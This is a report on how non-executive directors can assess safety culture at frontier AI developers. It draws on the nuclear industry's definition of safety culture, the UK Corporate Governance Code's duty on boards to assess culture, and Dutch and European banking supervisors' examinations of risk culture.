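# How boards can assess safety culture at AI developers

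## What safety culture is and what a part-time director can see of it

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with speed, cost or output. The term originated in the nuclear industry after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Railways, refineries and aircraft makers later adopted it, and researchers now apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

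An AI developer's board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and answers for the company's conduct. Many board members are non-executive directors, who hold no management job at the company and give it only part of their time. They can seldom check for themselves whether a safety test on a new model was any good. One proposal is that they should judge the company's safety culture instead. Whether they can depends on what culture is and how much of it they can see from the boardroom.

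### A definition from after Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. The group left its meaning open, and for some years people in the industry used the term with little guidance on how to assess safety culture. The group tried to fix this in a 1991 IAEA report, *Safety Culture*, which specialists call INSAG-4. The report defined safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

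In this definition, "characteristics and attitudes" covers both structure (who reports to whom, who can stop work) and habits of mind. "Overriding priority" means that safety takes precedence when it conflicts with the production schedule. "Warranted by their significance" means that attention should be proportionate. A culture that halts the plant for every trivial defect also fails the definition, because serious defects then have to compete with trivial ones for attention.

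The panel expected everyone who read its description to reply, "But this is what we do already". So it added an appendix of questions, meant for self-examination rather than as a yes/no checklist. Some of the questions are dull, but others are hard to fake an answer to, such as whether anyone can name a case in which a person's attitude to safety decided a promotion, or what an operator would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake.

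Seven years later, the IAEA (1998) acknowledged that the concept was widely known but that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a more recent IAEA definition, which adds "behaviours" to the characteristics and attitudes and is no longer limited to nuclear plants. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several other definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and acknowledges that none is universal.

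### What shows and what stays hidden

The advisory panel admitted that attitudes are intangible and proposed to judge them by their tangible signs. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein (2010) gave the standard account of why it is hard to know how far to trust such signs. He divided culture into three levels by how visible each is to an observer: artefacts, stated ("espoused") values, and basic assumptions.

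Artefacts are the things a visitor can see or hear, such as buildings, organisation charts, rituals and the way people talk to each other. An AI developer's internal web form for reporting safety concerns is an artefact.

Stated values are what members of the group say they believe and how they say they behave. For example, xAI, which develops the Grok models, promises in its safety framework that employees can report noncompliance anonymously and with protection from retaliation. A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out which model risks it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's promise and scores the company at 75% for speak-up culture. That score is based on the framework's text, so it doesn't show whether any employee has ever used the reporting channel.

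Basic assumptions are beliefs so settled that members of the group no longer notice them. For example, everyone at an AI developer might take for granted that an announced release date does not move. Nobody would have written this down, and staff would sincerely deny it if a director asked. But an engineer who found a worrying test result three days before release would describe it as something to fix in the next version, because no other response would come to mind.

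Schein also explained how such beliefs form. Somebody proposes a course of action, the group tries it, and it works. After enough repetitions, people forget that it was ever a proposal. Staff may see the first release with shortened testing as a gamble, but by the tenth, if nothing has visibly gone wrong, they treat shortened testing as normal.

An observer who sees only a company's artefacts and stated values can misjudge its culture. Artefacts are easy to see but hard to interpret. Schein's example is that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but Egyptian pyramids were tombs, while Maya pyramids were both temples and tombs. Visitors tend to interpret what they see according to their own expectations, so a director who overhears a loud argument about a launch may take it for healthy challenge or for disorder, depending on which companies they have known before. Stated values may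 be only aspirations. Hewlett-Packard was famous for espousing consensus and teamwork, yet engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

Contradictions can help uncover an organisation's underlying assumptions. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes Schein's advice to look for places where what people do conflicts with what the organisation declares, and then to ask what is driving the behaviour. A director may learn more about these assumptions from one release that went ahead against the company's written policy than from its mission statements.

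### Climate and compliance

People often confuse safety culture with two neighbouring things, both of which are easier to measure.

Safety climate is what staff say in a survey, at one moment, about how safety is treated where they work. Schein counted climate among the artefacts of a culture, as a product of its underlying assumptions. A survey can measure a good deal, such as whether people have psychological safety, the belief that they can raise a problem or admit a mistake without punishment. But respondents can only report what they notice. If everyone at a developer believes that release dates are fixed, they may honestly rate the company highly for safety because they have never seen a request for delay overruled, when in fact nobody has made one. Whether poor scores give warning of accidents is a separate empirical question. The staff survey at BP's Texas City refinery before the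 2005 explosion is directly relevant to it.

Safety culture also differs from compliance. In a culture of compliance, people do what the rules require and can prove it. The IAEA panel wanted that too, and asked whether staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods exist. But it held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically, so it also asked what operators do when they reach a mistaken step in a procedure. An operator who thinks only of compliance will carry out the step. The panel advised individuals to stop, think and seek help.

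Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model passes a certain score on a test of dangerous skills, and a new model scores just below it. The company has complied. But if a tester suspects that the test understates the model's skills, the company's safety culture determines how that suspicion is handled, and compliance records won't show how. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors check whether the organisation looks for hidden failures before they cause incidents, as well as whether safety policies exist. If *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is right that culture is not a component a company can install, a board cannot create this habit by ordering it.

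### Thirty days a year

The executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2024) found that directors of public companies spend an average of 242 hours a year on board duties, or about thirty working days, and directors of private companies spend 148 hours. Seventy per cent of respondents said their hours had gone up. An undated Spencer Stuart survey of only 95 directors gave a figure of 321 hours, and most respondents to Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment* put a directorship at 20 to 40 days. These surveys cover companies of every kind, and a director of a frontier developer may well work more, but the role would still take a small fraction of the hours of a full-time job.

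Directors spend much of their board time reading what management has written. Pantelides (2025), in *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, reports that the average set of papers for one board meeting at a company with more than £500 million in turnover now runs to 294 pages. Directors read up to 30 pages an hour and spend three to four hours on each set, so they read at most 120 pages. Forty-two per cent thought that management was not upfront enough about bad news in its briefing notes. Pantelides writes for Board Intelligence, a firm that advises boards on their papers and so has an interest in finding them bad. But PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026) reports a similar view among directors, 82% of whom saw room to improve their board materials.

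Pantelides counts an average of 11 agenda items per board meeting, which leaves at most 21 minutes for each. The *2024 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (Garcia, DeNicola and Hall, 2024) advises boards to put culture on the agenda at least once a year. On those averages, a board that did the minimum would spend at most 21 minutes a year on culture.

Directors may be at the company only a handful of times a year and often deal with the same few senior executives (PwC, 2018). Nearly two-thirds of directors told PwC that they judged culture partly by gut feeling from those encounters, although only 32% counted this among the most useful methods. In PwC's *Uncertainty and transformation in the modern boardroom* (2024), the share using gut feeling was slightly lower, at 59%, while 76% used staff turnover figures and 75% used staff survey results. Only a minority used exit interviews, which directors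 in 2018 had ranked among the most useful sources.

A director who wants better evidence than instinct has seven main places to look.

| Evidence | What the director receives | Who handles it first |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Scores by team, sometimes with written comments | Human resources, or a survey firm it hires |
| Speak-up data | Counts and outcomes of concerns that staff raise internally: volume, anonymity, time to close, share upheld, claims of retaliation | Usually the compliance or legal department |
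| Exit interviews | The reasons people give for leaving | Human resources |
| Internal audit | Findings on whether teams follow the company's own rules | Internal auditors, who often report to a board committee |
| Site visits | Conversation with staff at their place of work | Whoever plans the visit and picks the staff |
| Outside assessors | A judgement based on interviews, documents and observation | Whoever hires the assessors and sets their scope |
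| Incident reviews | An account of what went wrong and what changed afterwards | Often the managers of the team concerned |

The right-hand column is discouraging because, in most rows, somebody who works for the chief executive collects, selects or summarises the material before a director sees it. A board can change that in some cases, for instance by commissioning an independent assessment, which is a culture review by people who do not report to the managers under review. Several of the IAEA panel's questions are also about whether staff contribute directly, including whether operating staff attend board-level meetings to discuss the safety of their plants and whether the people involved in an incident have a say in the final report on it.

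Most items in the middle column are artefacts in Schein's sense, and they are hard to interpret. If staff at a developer filed four safety concerns last year, little may have been wrong, or people may have been afraid to write, and a director can't tell which from the number alone. Nuclear assessors therefore compare several independent kinds of evidence before they conclude anything, a practice called triangulation.

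### The proposal, and two doubts about it

One reason to ask directors to judge culture is that they would find it hard to judge the technology directly. In PwC's 2026 survey, 71% of directors named AI as the leading skill their board needed to strengthen. Boards could recruit people who understand the technology, but only 27% of directors rated specialised expertise as very important in a new director, against 81% for fit with the board's culture and ways of working. Even an expert recruit would have thirty days a year to follow work that full-time researchers struggle to keep up with.

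Conduct is different because, the argument goes, people who have spent a career in organisations can judge it without knowing the science. They can ask whether a bad safety test result moved the release date, whether the board heard about it before or after the decision, what happened to the employee who objected, and who got promoted that year. A lay person can understand the answers. Most of the questions in the IAEA appendix are of this kind, and someone who knows no reactor physics could put them to a plant manager.

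Directors also have one advantage over any outside inspector, because they are present for some of the company's decisions about policy and resources. The panel argued that an assessment of an operating company has to start at the top, because those decisions show what priority safety really has. Directors approve the budget for safety staff and the executives' bonus targets, and they can see whether safety comes up before anyone asks about it.

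The first doubt is that culture is especially hard to see from the top. Schein tells of a subordinate who knows that the boss's plan will fail but keeps quiet to avoid embarrassing the boss. Asked directly, the subordinate may even endorse the plan, and when it fails may blame bad luck. Schein's story involves American managers and Asian staff, but the same thing can happen wherever staff would rather not embarrass their superiors. Information may pass through several such conversations before it reaches a non-executive director. Directors may also share the assumption they are supposed to detect. A board that has approved ten release dates and never seen one slip has learned, like the engineers, to expect that release dates won't move.

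The second doubt is that nobody can judge culture without technical knowledge. Alice Perkins once chaired the Post Office, the British company that for years wrongly prosecuted branch managers using evidence from a faulty computer system called Horizon. In testimony that Pantelides quotes, Perkins told the public inquiry, "I wasn't familiar with the IT language," and said she lacked the instincts on IT matters that served her elsewhere. INSAG-4 itself supports this doubt. Its first question about safety at board level is whether the board has expertise in nuclear plant safety, and its definition of safety culture requires that issues get the attention "warranted by their significance". A director can find out that managers closed an engineer's complaint in two days, politely and with a written reason, but judging whether two days was enough requires knowing how serious the complaint was.

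## The UK Corporate Governance Code: a duty on boards to assess culture

Directors of most large companies on the London stock market already have the job that the proposal would give to directors of AI developers. Since 2018 the UK Corporate Governance Code has included a provision that boards should assess and monitor their company's culture. The provision applies across industries, including retail, mining and software. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK regulator for audit and corporate reporting, writes the Code and each year publishes a review of annual reports from a sample of companies, usually 100.

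### What boards have to do

The Code consists of short principles and more detailed provisions. Under Principle B, the board sets the company's purpose, values and strategy, and should "satisfy itself that these and its culture are all aligned". Directors must also promote "the desired culture".

Provision 2 turns the principle into a task for boards, which in the 2018 version was to assess and monitor culture. The current 2024 version, which applies to financial years from 1 January 2025, extends this to "how the desired culture has been embedded", according to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*. As the law firm Clifford Chance's *Embedding culture under the UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) explains, a board that finds policy, practices or behaviour out of line with the company's purpose, values and strategy should seek assurance that management has taken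 corrective action. The annual report should then explain what the board did.

The added words make the duty harder to meet. Under the 2018 wording, a board could look at the staff survey once a year and fairly claim to have monitored culture. To judge whether the culture it wants is embedded, a board has to compare that culture with how people behave. For example, an AI developer's board might declare that any employee may halt a release. That value is embedded if a junior tester would halt a release the night before launch without first weighing the personal consequences. In Schein's terms, the stated value would then have become a basic assumption.

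The board chooses the desired culture, and the Code does not require it to put safety first, whereas the nuclear definition does. A developer that valued speed above everything, and whose staff rushed as a result, would have a culture aligned with its strategy. The remedy is also weak, because the managers who assure the board that they have fixed a problem may be the ones who caused it.

Provision 6, on workforce concerns, is more concrete. Staff should have a way to raise concerns in confidence, and anonymously if they wish. The board should routinely review this channel and the reports that come through it, and make sure that someone independent investigates and that action follows. The Code therefore calls more clearly for the whole board to review speak-up data than any of the other six kinds of evidence a director might use.

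### Comply or explain

The Financial Conduct Authority's Listing Rules require a company to apply every principle and describe how it has done so. But a company may depart from a provision if it discloses the departure and gives its reasons, an arrangement known as "comply or explain". A board therefore can't opt out of Principle B, but it could decline to assess how far its culture has taken hold and tell shareholders why. No official approves the explanation, but shareholders who find it unconvincing can vote against the board at the annual meeting.

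The FRC encourages companies to use this freedom. Its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) found that some companies were afraid to do so because they expected to lose votes if they admitted a departure. It also found vague explanations, and a few companies that had departed from a provision without disclosing it. The number of companies in the sample that admitted at least one departure fell from 63 in 2023 to 28 in 2024, mainly because more companies had brought executives' pensions into line with those of other staff.

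### From a study to a provision

The duty to assess culture grew out of the FRC's 2016 study, *Corporate Culture and the Role of Boards*, which described how boards were dealing with culture and collected examples of good practice. At that point the FRC meant to go no further than guidance. Deloitte's (2016) summary for directors reported that the FRC planned no change to the Code as a result of the study.

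Two years later the FRC changed the Code anyway, publishing the revised text on 16 July 2018 with new guidance on board effectiveness. By then two parliamentary committees had blamed a "rotten corporate culture" for the collapse of the construction company Carillion, according to *Corporate governance and culture*, a briefing from the internal auditors' institute, the IIA. In the FRC podcast *Strategies and reporting insights of embedding corporate culture*, a staff member said the 2016 study had helped shape the regulator's thinking on the 2018 Code.

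The FRC (2021) followed with a report on creating a positive culture, which identified better use of data as a key to assessing culture well. It then consulted on the Code again and published the present version in January 2024. The accompanying guidance condenses the earlier publications into a single resource, according to the Institute of Business Ethics (IBE, 2024).

### Where directors should look

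According to the 2016 study, human resources, internal audit, risk and compliance, the company secretary and the external auditor could help a board understand culture. Of these, only the external auditor works outside the company, and its main job is to audit the accounts.

The 2018 guidance turned from people to data. Its suggested sources included:

- staff turnover, absenteeism and exit interviews
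- training records, and decisions on recruitment, reward and promotion
- whistleblowing data and the use of non-disclosure agreements
- health and safety data, including near misses
- how promptly the company pays its suppliers
- attitudes to regulators and to internal audit.

The guidance also described warning signs, among them a dominant chief executive, pressure to meet the numbers and a lack of openness to challenge.

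Supplier payment may be among the best items on the list, though it seems out of place. It shows how a company treats people who have little power over it, and measuring it doesn't require a questionnaire. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer might be to compare the number of days its safety testers were promised before each release with the number they got.

No single item on the list reveals much about culture on its own. Tracy Gordon, who advises boards for Deloitte, described the skill in *Company culture at the heart of the Code changes* as reading between the lines of the data and joining the dots. She thought boards were well placed to do this because they receive information from several departments and directors can stand back from all of them. Her argument is sound, but it assumes that the departments pass the relevant information to the board.

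The Code does not require anyone to verify a board's view of culture, but 28 of the 100 companies in the FRC's 2024 review reported some form of culture assurance, mostly by internal audit or an outside firm. The auditors usually looked at standards, training and conduct in areas such as ethics, risk controls, health and safety, and speak-up arrangements, which is largely an audit of compliance. Only a few companies reported that their auditors also examined whether behaviour reflected the company's purpose and values.

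Internal auditors at Virgin Money, a British bank, went further by running staff surveys, holding focus groups with leaders and other employees, and interviewing selected people in depth. They then compared the culture the bank intended with the one its staff experienced. The method resembles the triangulation that nuclear assessors use. That year the audit covered one part of the business, Business Operations, and the results went to the board's audit committee. An AI developer's auditors could do the same with the team that tests models for dangerous skills, and a non-executive director would not need to understand the tests to follow the auditors' findings.

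### What companies report

The numbers in the FRC's reviews get smaller as its questions get more specific.

| FRC review | What companies put in their annual reports | Companies out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Directors met staff face to face | 75 |
| 2025 | Any detail of what they discussed or heard | 25 |
| 2024 | An explicit mention of embedding culture | 61 |
| 2024 | A fair amount of detail on assessing and monitoring culture | 42 |
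| 2024 | A clear set of culture metrics and targets | Over 20 |
| 2024 | An account, in the governance report, of how the board promotes the culture | 4 |

In the 2024 review, 61 companies mentioned embedding their culture, up from 37 three years before. But 24 of the 61 only listed it among other things, 19 gave a simple narrative, and 18 went further. Over the same three years, the number of companies that explicitly discussed whether their culture matched their purpose, values and strategy fell from 60 to 40, and the FRC found only a quarter of those 40 discussions insightful. Forty-six companies made no direct reference to directors promoting the culture, and another 28 mentioned the board without describing anything it had done. A few cited an outside evaluator who had judged their board effective at promoting culture, but gave no evidence for the judgement.

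Companies mostly cite metrics on health and safety (such as accidents at work), staff engagement, diversity (chiefly the share of women) and Net Promoter Score, which measures how willing people are to recommend a company. Few set targets that involve customers or suppliers, and fewer still tie pay to the results. *Governance is growing but is it growing in the right places*, a 2025 review by Grant Thornton, found that 13% of companies included culture in the measures for annual bonuses and 6% included it in long-term incentive plans. Boards set executives' pay themselves, so this is one sign of priorities they can check without relying on anyone's report.

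The FRC did not count how many boards had taken action on culture in either year. In 2024 it complained that companies were describing more policies and practices, and fewer of the board's actions during the year. The closest figures are those on staff engagement in the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2025* (2025). Only 25 companies gave any detail of their conversations with staff, and even fewer usefully explained what came of them. Three said only that the board had summarised the issues and passed them to management with suggested actions. The FRC praised disclosures of this kind as concise evidence of genuine engagement, which suggests that the general standard was low. At 60 companies a designated non-executive director was responsible for hearing from the workforce, but 16 of them did not say whether that director had engaged with any employees during the year.

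The 2025 review also gives examples of what the FRC calls boilerplate, generic statements that could appear in any company's report. One is "People are central to our success." Under the heading "Feedback", a few companies wrote that employees had said they were satisfied working there. Several copied out Principle B and added that the board had satisfied itself on the point.

Even the passages that the FRC held up as good practice report few findings. The three below describe work that boards did, but none mentions a problem that the directors found. The estate agent Foxtons listed steps to make staff more aware of its speak-up channels and to improve the papers its board uses to monitor culture. Haleon, a consumer health company, described a thorough review by its board that led to a "culture road map" with milestones. Smith+Nephew, which makes medical devices, reported five listening sessions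 with directors, 4,346 survey comments read and an engagement score of 92%.

In November 2026 the FRC published its first review of reports under the 2024 Code. Its headline findings included no figure for culture, but one is directly relevant. According to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), companies too often reported what the board had reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result. Deloitte's *Corporate reporting insights 2026* was slightly more positive about the new wording in Provision 2, finding that some boards had shown how they use their monitoring to confirm that the desired culture is in place. However, a board that monitors culture in order to confirm it may overlook evidence of problems.

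### Does the duty produce knowledge?

An obvious objection is that boards might meet a duty to report on culture by writing about it without properly assessing it. The Risk Coalition's *Losing sight of culture-related risks* adds that the duty may do harm, because tick-box reporting on popular topics could draw boards' attention away from less obvious risks. For example, an AI developer could report a lower accident rate and a higher share of women in senior jobs every year while its testers quietly learned not to hold up a launch.

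The pattern of departures from the Code supports the objection. In 2025 the most common departures concerned who sits on board committees, how long the chair has served, the chair's independence and external reviews of the board. In 2026, when the number of companies with a departure rose to 39, the most common again concerned the chair and board reviews. Outsiders can check most of these. Provision 2 was not among the most common departures in either year, which suggests either that nearly every board assesses culture properly or that it is very hard for outsiders to tell when one does not.

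The FRC concedes much of this. Board Intelligence quotes its former chief executive, Jon Thompson, describing box-ticking as "paying lip service to the spirit of the Code". The regulator has responded by seeking better reporting rather than making the rule stricter. A new Principle C in the 2024 Code directs companies to report on board decisions and their outcomes, and the FRC keeps asking for shorter reports with fewer policies. It also defends flexibility. Mark Babington, its executive director of regulatory standards, argued in the FRC's 2026 announcement that it matters whether a company explains its approach convincingly, not how many provisions it departs from.

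That is a reasonable answer for investors, who have only the annual report to go on. It is less useful for judging whether directors know their own company. A board that found frightened testers at an AI developer would have strong reason to leave this out of a public document, so thin text doesn't prove that the board is ignorant. Company staff can also write a fluent account without any director having learned anything. Because the FRC reviews documents, it can't tell which boards are informed. Banking supervisors, by contrast, can examine a bank's culture directly.

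The duty may still be worth having for its effects before anyone writes the report. It gives a non-executive director a standing reason to put culture on the agenda and ask for the whistleblowing reports without seeming to accuse anybody. It may also have helped persuade some companies to have their internal auditors assess culture, the practice in these reviews most likely to give a board new information.

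### Which AI developers the Code reaches

The Code applies to none of the leading frontier developers. It covers companies in the commercial companies or closed-ended investment funds category of the UK's official list, wherever they are registered. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have no such listing. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Alphabet, whose shares trade in New York.

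The companies the Code covers mostly use AI or build products on it. RELX, for example, is a London-listed publisher that sells AI research tools to lawyers. In the FRC's 2026 sample, 95 of the 100 companies mentioned AI in their annual reports and 68 considered it within their risk frameworks.

Large private companies in the UK have a lighter duty. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC review of corporate governance reporting by large private companies* explains that they must publish a statement of their governance arrangements if they have more than 2,000 employees or pass certain financial thresholds. Many use the Wates Principles, a voluntary code under which the board should align the company's culture with its purpose. A frontier developer's British subsidiary could grow large enough to have to publish a statement. But the statement would cover the subsidiary's own board,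 and the parent company would normally decide whether to release a model.

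## Banking supervisors: how they examine risk culture, and the ECB's abandoned guide

Boards that follow the UK Code describe their own culture, and nobody with legal powers checks the description. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can demand board minutes, question directors individually and, in the Netherlands, sit in on a board meeting.

Supervisors use "risk culture" to mean a bank's norms and behaviour around taking, reporting and challenging risk. Weak risk culture was a root cause of the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Supervisors had always formed a view of each bank's attitude to risk, but they did not necessarily tell the bank's board what that view was.

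### Four indicators

The FSB's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014) gave supervisors a framework for assessing risk culture. The FSB deliberately set no target culture. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) lists the framework's four indicators as tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives.

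The Financial Stability Board's 2013 consultation draft on risk culture explained four indicators that supervisors can use. Tone from the top is sound if leaders act on the values they profess. Accountability means that employees at every level know they will answer for the risks they take. Challenge requires decision-making that allows for a range of views. Incentives include promotion as well as pay.

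These indicators are rather abstract, so the table gives one observable sign of each. The sign for tone from the top comes from the FSB's draft. The other bank examples come from the *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) by the European Central Bank (ECB), the euro area's banking supervisor. The guide used almost the same four headings.

| Indicator | A sign at a bank | A possible equivalent at an AI developer |
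|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | How quickly managers fix problems that directors, supervisors or auditors raise | How long a warning from the safety testers stays open |
| Accountability | Whether executives' performance reviews count audit findings they left unresolved | Whether anyone's review counts safeguards that were promised and never built |
| Communication and challenge | Whether executives filter the risk department's reports before approval | Whether product managers edit the test results that directors read |
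| Incentives | Whether the bank ever uses its right to claw back a bonus | Whether a team that cut testing short still gets its launch bonus |

The FSB wanted supervisors to consider the indicators together, because any one of them can be misleading. For example, managers who close every audit finding within a week may be diligent or may be closing them too easily. In its draft, the FSB also advised supervisors to ask why a bank keeps producing the same findings, and to gather evidence from all their ordinary work so that banks would not treat culture as another compliance exercise. It also saw a role for non-executive directors from healthcare or nuclear energy, who would bring habits from industries that depend on a sound risk culture.

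### Inside a Dutch examination

In 2010, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, went further and created a separate kind of examination for behaviour and culture. Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, found no earlier regulator that had supervised the culture of whole groups in this way. DNB recruited four organisational psychologists, two specialists in managing change and two lawyers with banking experience. According to FINSIA, a professional body for people in Australian finance, the team later grew to 13 people and carried out about 100 assessments in its first eight years.

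DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a book the central bank published in 2015 for fellow supervisors, explains the method in detail. It compares culture to an iceberg, adapting Schein's three levels. Behaviour is visible above the water. Group dynamics, such as who defers to whom, lie below the surface, and mindset, DNB's counterpart to Schein's basic assumptions, lies at the bottom.

An examination often begins because supervisors suspect a problem. One midsize institution had a history of integrity problems, and fining it and strengthening the position of its risk managers had not made much difference. The supervisors who dealt with it every week told their colleagues that "there's something about the way these people behave" that they could not grasp, and asked the behaviour specialists to find out what it was.

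The specialists first do desk research. They read about the institution's business model, committees, staff surveys and succession plans, and talk to its regular supervisors. From this they form a question. At one large institution, for instance, nobody outside could tell which of its two boards was in charge. (Dutch financial companies have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, whose members correspond to non-executive directors.)

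Supervisors then choose one strategic decision, such as a merger or the launch of a new product, and trace it through the minutes and planning papers. This may be the most useful part of the method for a non-executive director. Executives can answer general questions about culture in general terms, but a director can check their account of a specific decision against dates, documents and the people who were in the room. At an AI developer, the obvious decision to trace would be the most recent release of a major model.

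Before the interviews, each board member fills in a self-assessment of how the board decides and communicates. Some have struggled with it, and a few sent their CV instead, or a letter explaining that they did not understand the questions. DNB generally insisted on an answer.

The examiners rely mainly on interviews with members of both boards, staff and sometimes people in risk, compliance or audit. They follow a prepared list of questions but can depart from it. They ask what each person was supposed to do in the chosen decision and what they actually did, and note any differences. They also listen for odd words. On one board everybody kept mentioning "respect", so the examiners asked each member what it meant. They concluded that the directors were still being polite to each other, as new groups are, and that this stopped them from criticising one another plainly.

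The quantitative data come from a survey of employees at all levels, which measures how they perceive decisions, leadership and communication. It is the banking counterpart of a safety climate survey.

Late in the examination, two examiners usually attend a board meeting. They watch who speaks, how often and for how long, whom the chair invites to talk, whose remarks change the discussion and how the others look while they listen. They pay little attention to the subject being discussed. Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, had doubted that observing a meeting would work, but told a Dutch magazine that "within a few minutes it was a totally normal meeting". DNB accepts that a single meeting proves little and uses the observation mainly to confirm or correct the view it has already formed.

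DNB assumes that examiners are biased too, so it checks their findings in several steps. The examiners first sort their own notes individually, so that nobody's view settles the matter early. The team then compares notes and accepts a pattern only if several instruments support it. Supervisors who took no part in the examination, including some from the Dutch markets regulator, challenge the conclusions. The team then settles on a rating of red, orange or green, which colleagues challenge again.

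DNB relies more on a conversation with the board than on written reports, because it wants directors to recognise the problem and take responsibility for it. It encourages boards rated green. Boards rated red cannot see their own unsound behaviour, and DNB applies pressure and, if necessary, formal measures. Orange cases are the most difficult, because the risks are serious but have seldom caused large losses yet, so the board may sincerely believe that nothing is wrong. An AI developer with a bad habit could stay orange for years, until it trains a model capable enough for the habit to matter.

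The board has to fix the problems, whatever the rating. DNB considers the institution responsible for dealing with a dominant chief executive, and it returns later to check whether anything has changed.

### What the examiners found, and whether it helped

By 2015 DNB had carried out more than 50 examinations, and more than half of the boards it assessed had serious problems with their culture. This figure can't be applied to boards in general, because DNB mostly examines institutions it already has concerns about. Examiners found chief executives whom nobody contradicted, and boards that made their real decisions informally, which left the official structure irrelevant. Some board members lost their jobs as a result of the supervision.

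DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reported on 19 banks examined since 2015. Many had improved how they prepared decisions, and about half had senior managers whom employees saw as role models. About half also overrated their own risk culture. Senior managers at one bank thought they were "invincible" at managing risk and barely looked for improvements. An Australian inquiry found that Commonwealth Bank had also overrated its risk culture.

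Two of DNB's findings concern the information that reaches directors. At many of the banks, senior managers wanted quick solutions and treated employees who brought them problems as incompetent. Staff learned to keep problems to themselves, and management received overly positive reports. Another bank put risk management high on its agenda, but its leaders noticed only commercial successes and said nothing when staff turned down business because it was too risky. Employees concluded that commercial success was what counted, which a director could not have learned from the bank's strategy papers.

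The supervisory boards tended to ignore how the executives worked together. When a conflict broke out, the boards intervened late and replaced one or two people, and in most cases the problems came back under their successors.

It is harder to say whether the examinations changed anything. DNB saw progress, but it was assessing its own programme and comparing different kinds of institutions. The earlier set included insurers and pension funds, while the later one consisted only of banks, nine of them from outside the Netherlands. A Dutch consultancy evaluated the programme favourably after hearing from board members at nine institutions, among others. DNB still supervised those board members, which may have made them less willing to criticise it.

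Conley and colleagues provide the best outside assessment. They interviewed 25 people, including DNB staff, executives and advisers to the industry, and concluded that the response to the programme was generally positive but that its tangible effect "remains unproven". They interviewed only people who agreed to talk. Several bankers refused, and some of them may have had bad experiences.

Interviewees disagreed most sharply about the observed meetings. One banker recalled the examiners saying that a real "macho" chief executive could keep up an act for only half an hour. But one chief executive said his board settled its disagreements beforehand in case the examiners misread them, and an adviser had clients who postponed sensitive topics until DNB had left. If this is common, examiners who attend one meeting may see less disagreement than a board usually has, and a director who visits a safety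 team for an afternoon could be misled in the same way.

Others objected that DNB looked too little below the top of the bank. One banker thought that middle managers determine a bank's culture. Interviewees suggested remedies such as giving examiners three months inside a bank with no instructions. Older directors were also annoyed at having a 32-year-old in the room judging their work.

DNB also had successes. It identified one dysfunctional chief executive and persuaded him to leave, and he later thanked the examiners because he had not known how to go. A lawyer who advised many boards said that supervisory boards now asked management tougher questions, but attributed this to directors' fear of losing their approval to hold office. Dutch directors must pass a "fit and proper" test, and many believed that a bad culture finding would count against them. DNB staff denied any direct link between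 culture findings and the test.

The lawyer may have been right that people rarely change without a sanction. A board that commissions an independent assessment has its own sanction, because it can dismiss the chief executive, but it needs to be willing to do so.

DNB admitted in 2023 that supervisors' detailed questions and demands for action may encourage the same rush to quick fixes that supervisors criticise. The head of the team, Wijnand Nuijts, told FINSIA that the method was no panacea.

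### The ECB's draft guide

In July 2024, after concluding that euro-area banks' progress on governance and risk culture was generally insufficient, the ECB tried to set out its expectations in one document. In the draft guide, it expected each bank to define its culture, measure whether people adhere to it, and have its board discuss the results regularly. It also expected banks to make sure staff could speak up and report mistakes, and to base managers' pay partly on whether they fix the problems auditors and supervisors find.

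The draft also described good practices that the ECB had seen, such as a risk culture dashboard and an improvement plan that the bank reviews every six months. It listed red flags for both governance and behaviour. The governance red flags included having few formally independent board members and deficiencies in the whistleblowing process. The behavioural red flags included staff who dismiss compliance, power concentrated in a few managers and a culture of fear in which people don't report mistakes.

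A director of an AI developer could use most of the ECB's list unchanged in a board meeting, but some items are harder to establish than others. Anyone with the annual report can count the independent directors, but detecting a culture of fear takes something like the Dutch examinations, and even then a bank could dispute the finding. The ECB warned that the flags were only early signals, to be weighed together and case by case, because a deficiency might have causes other than culture.

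The consultation drew more than 1,000 comments. On 26 June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would replace the draft with a report "focused exclusively on good practices". It plans to publish the report in the first quarter of 2027, after the European Banking Authority finishes revising its guidelines on internal governance. The decision was part of a wider review of about 130 publications, of which the ECB discontinued around 40.

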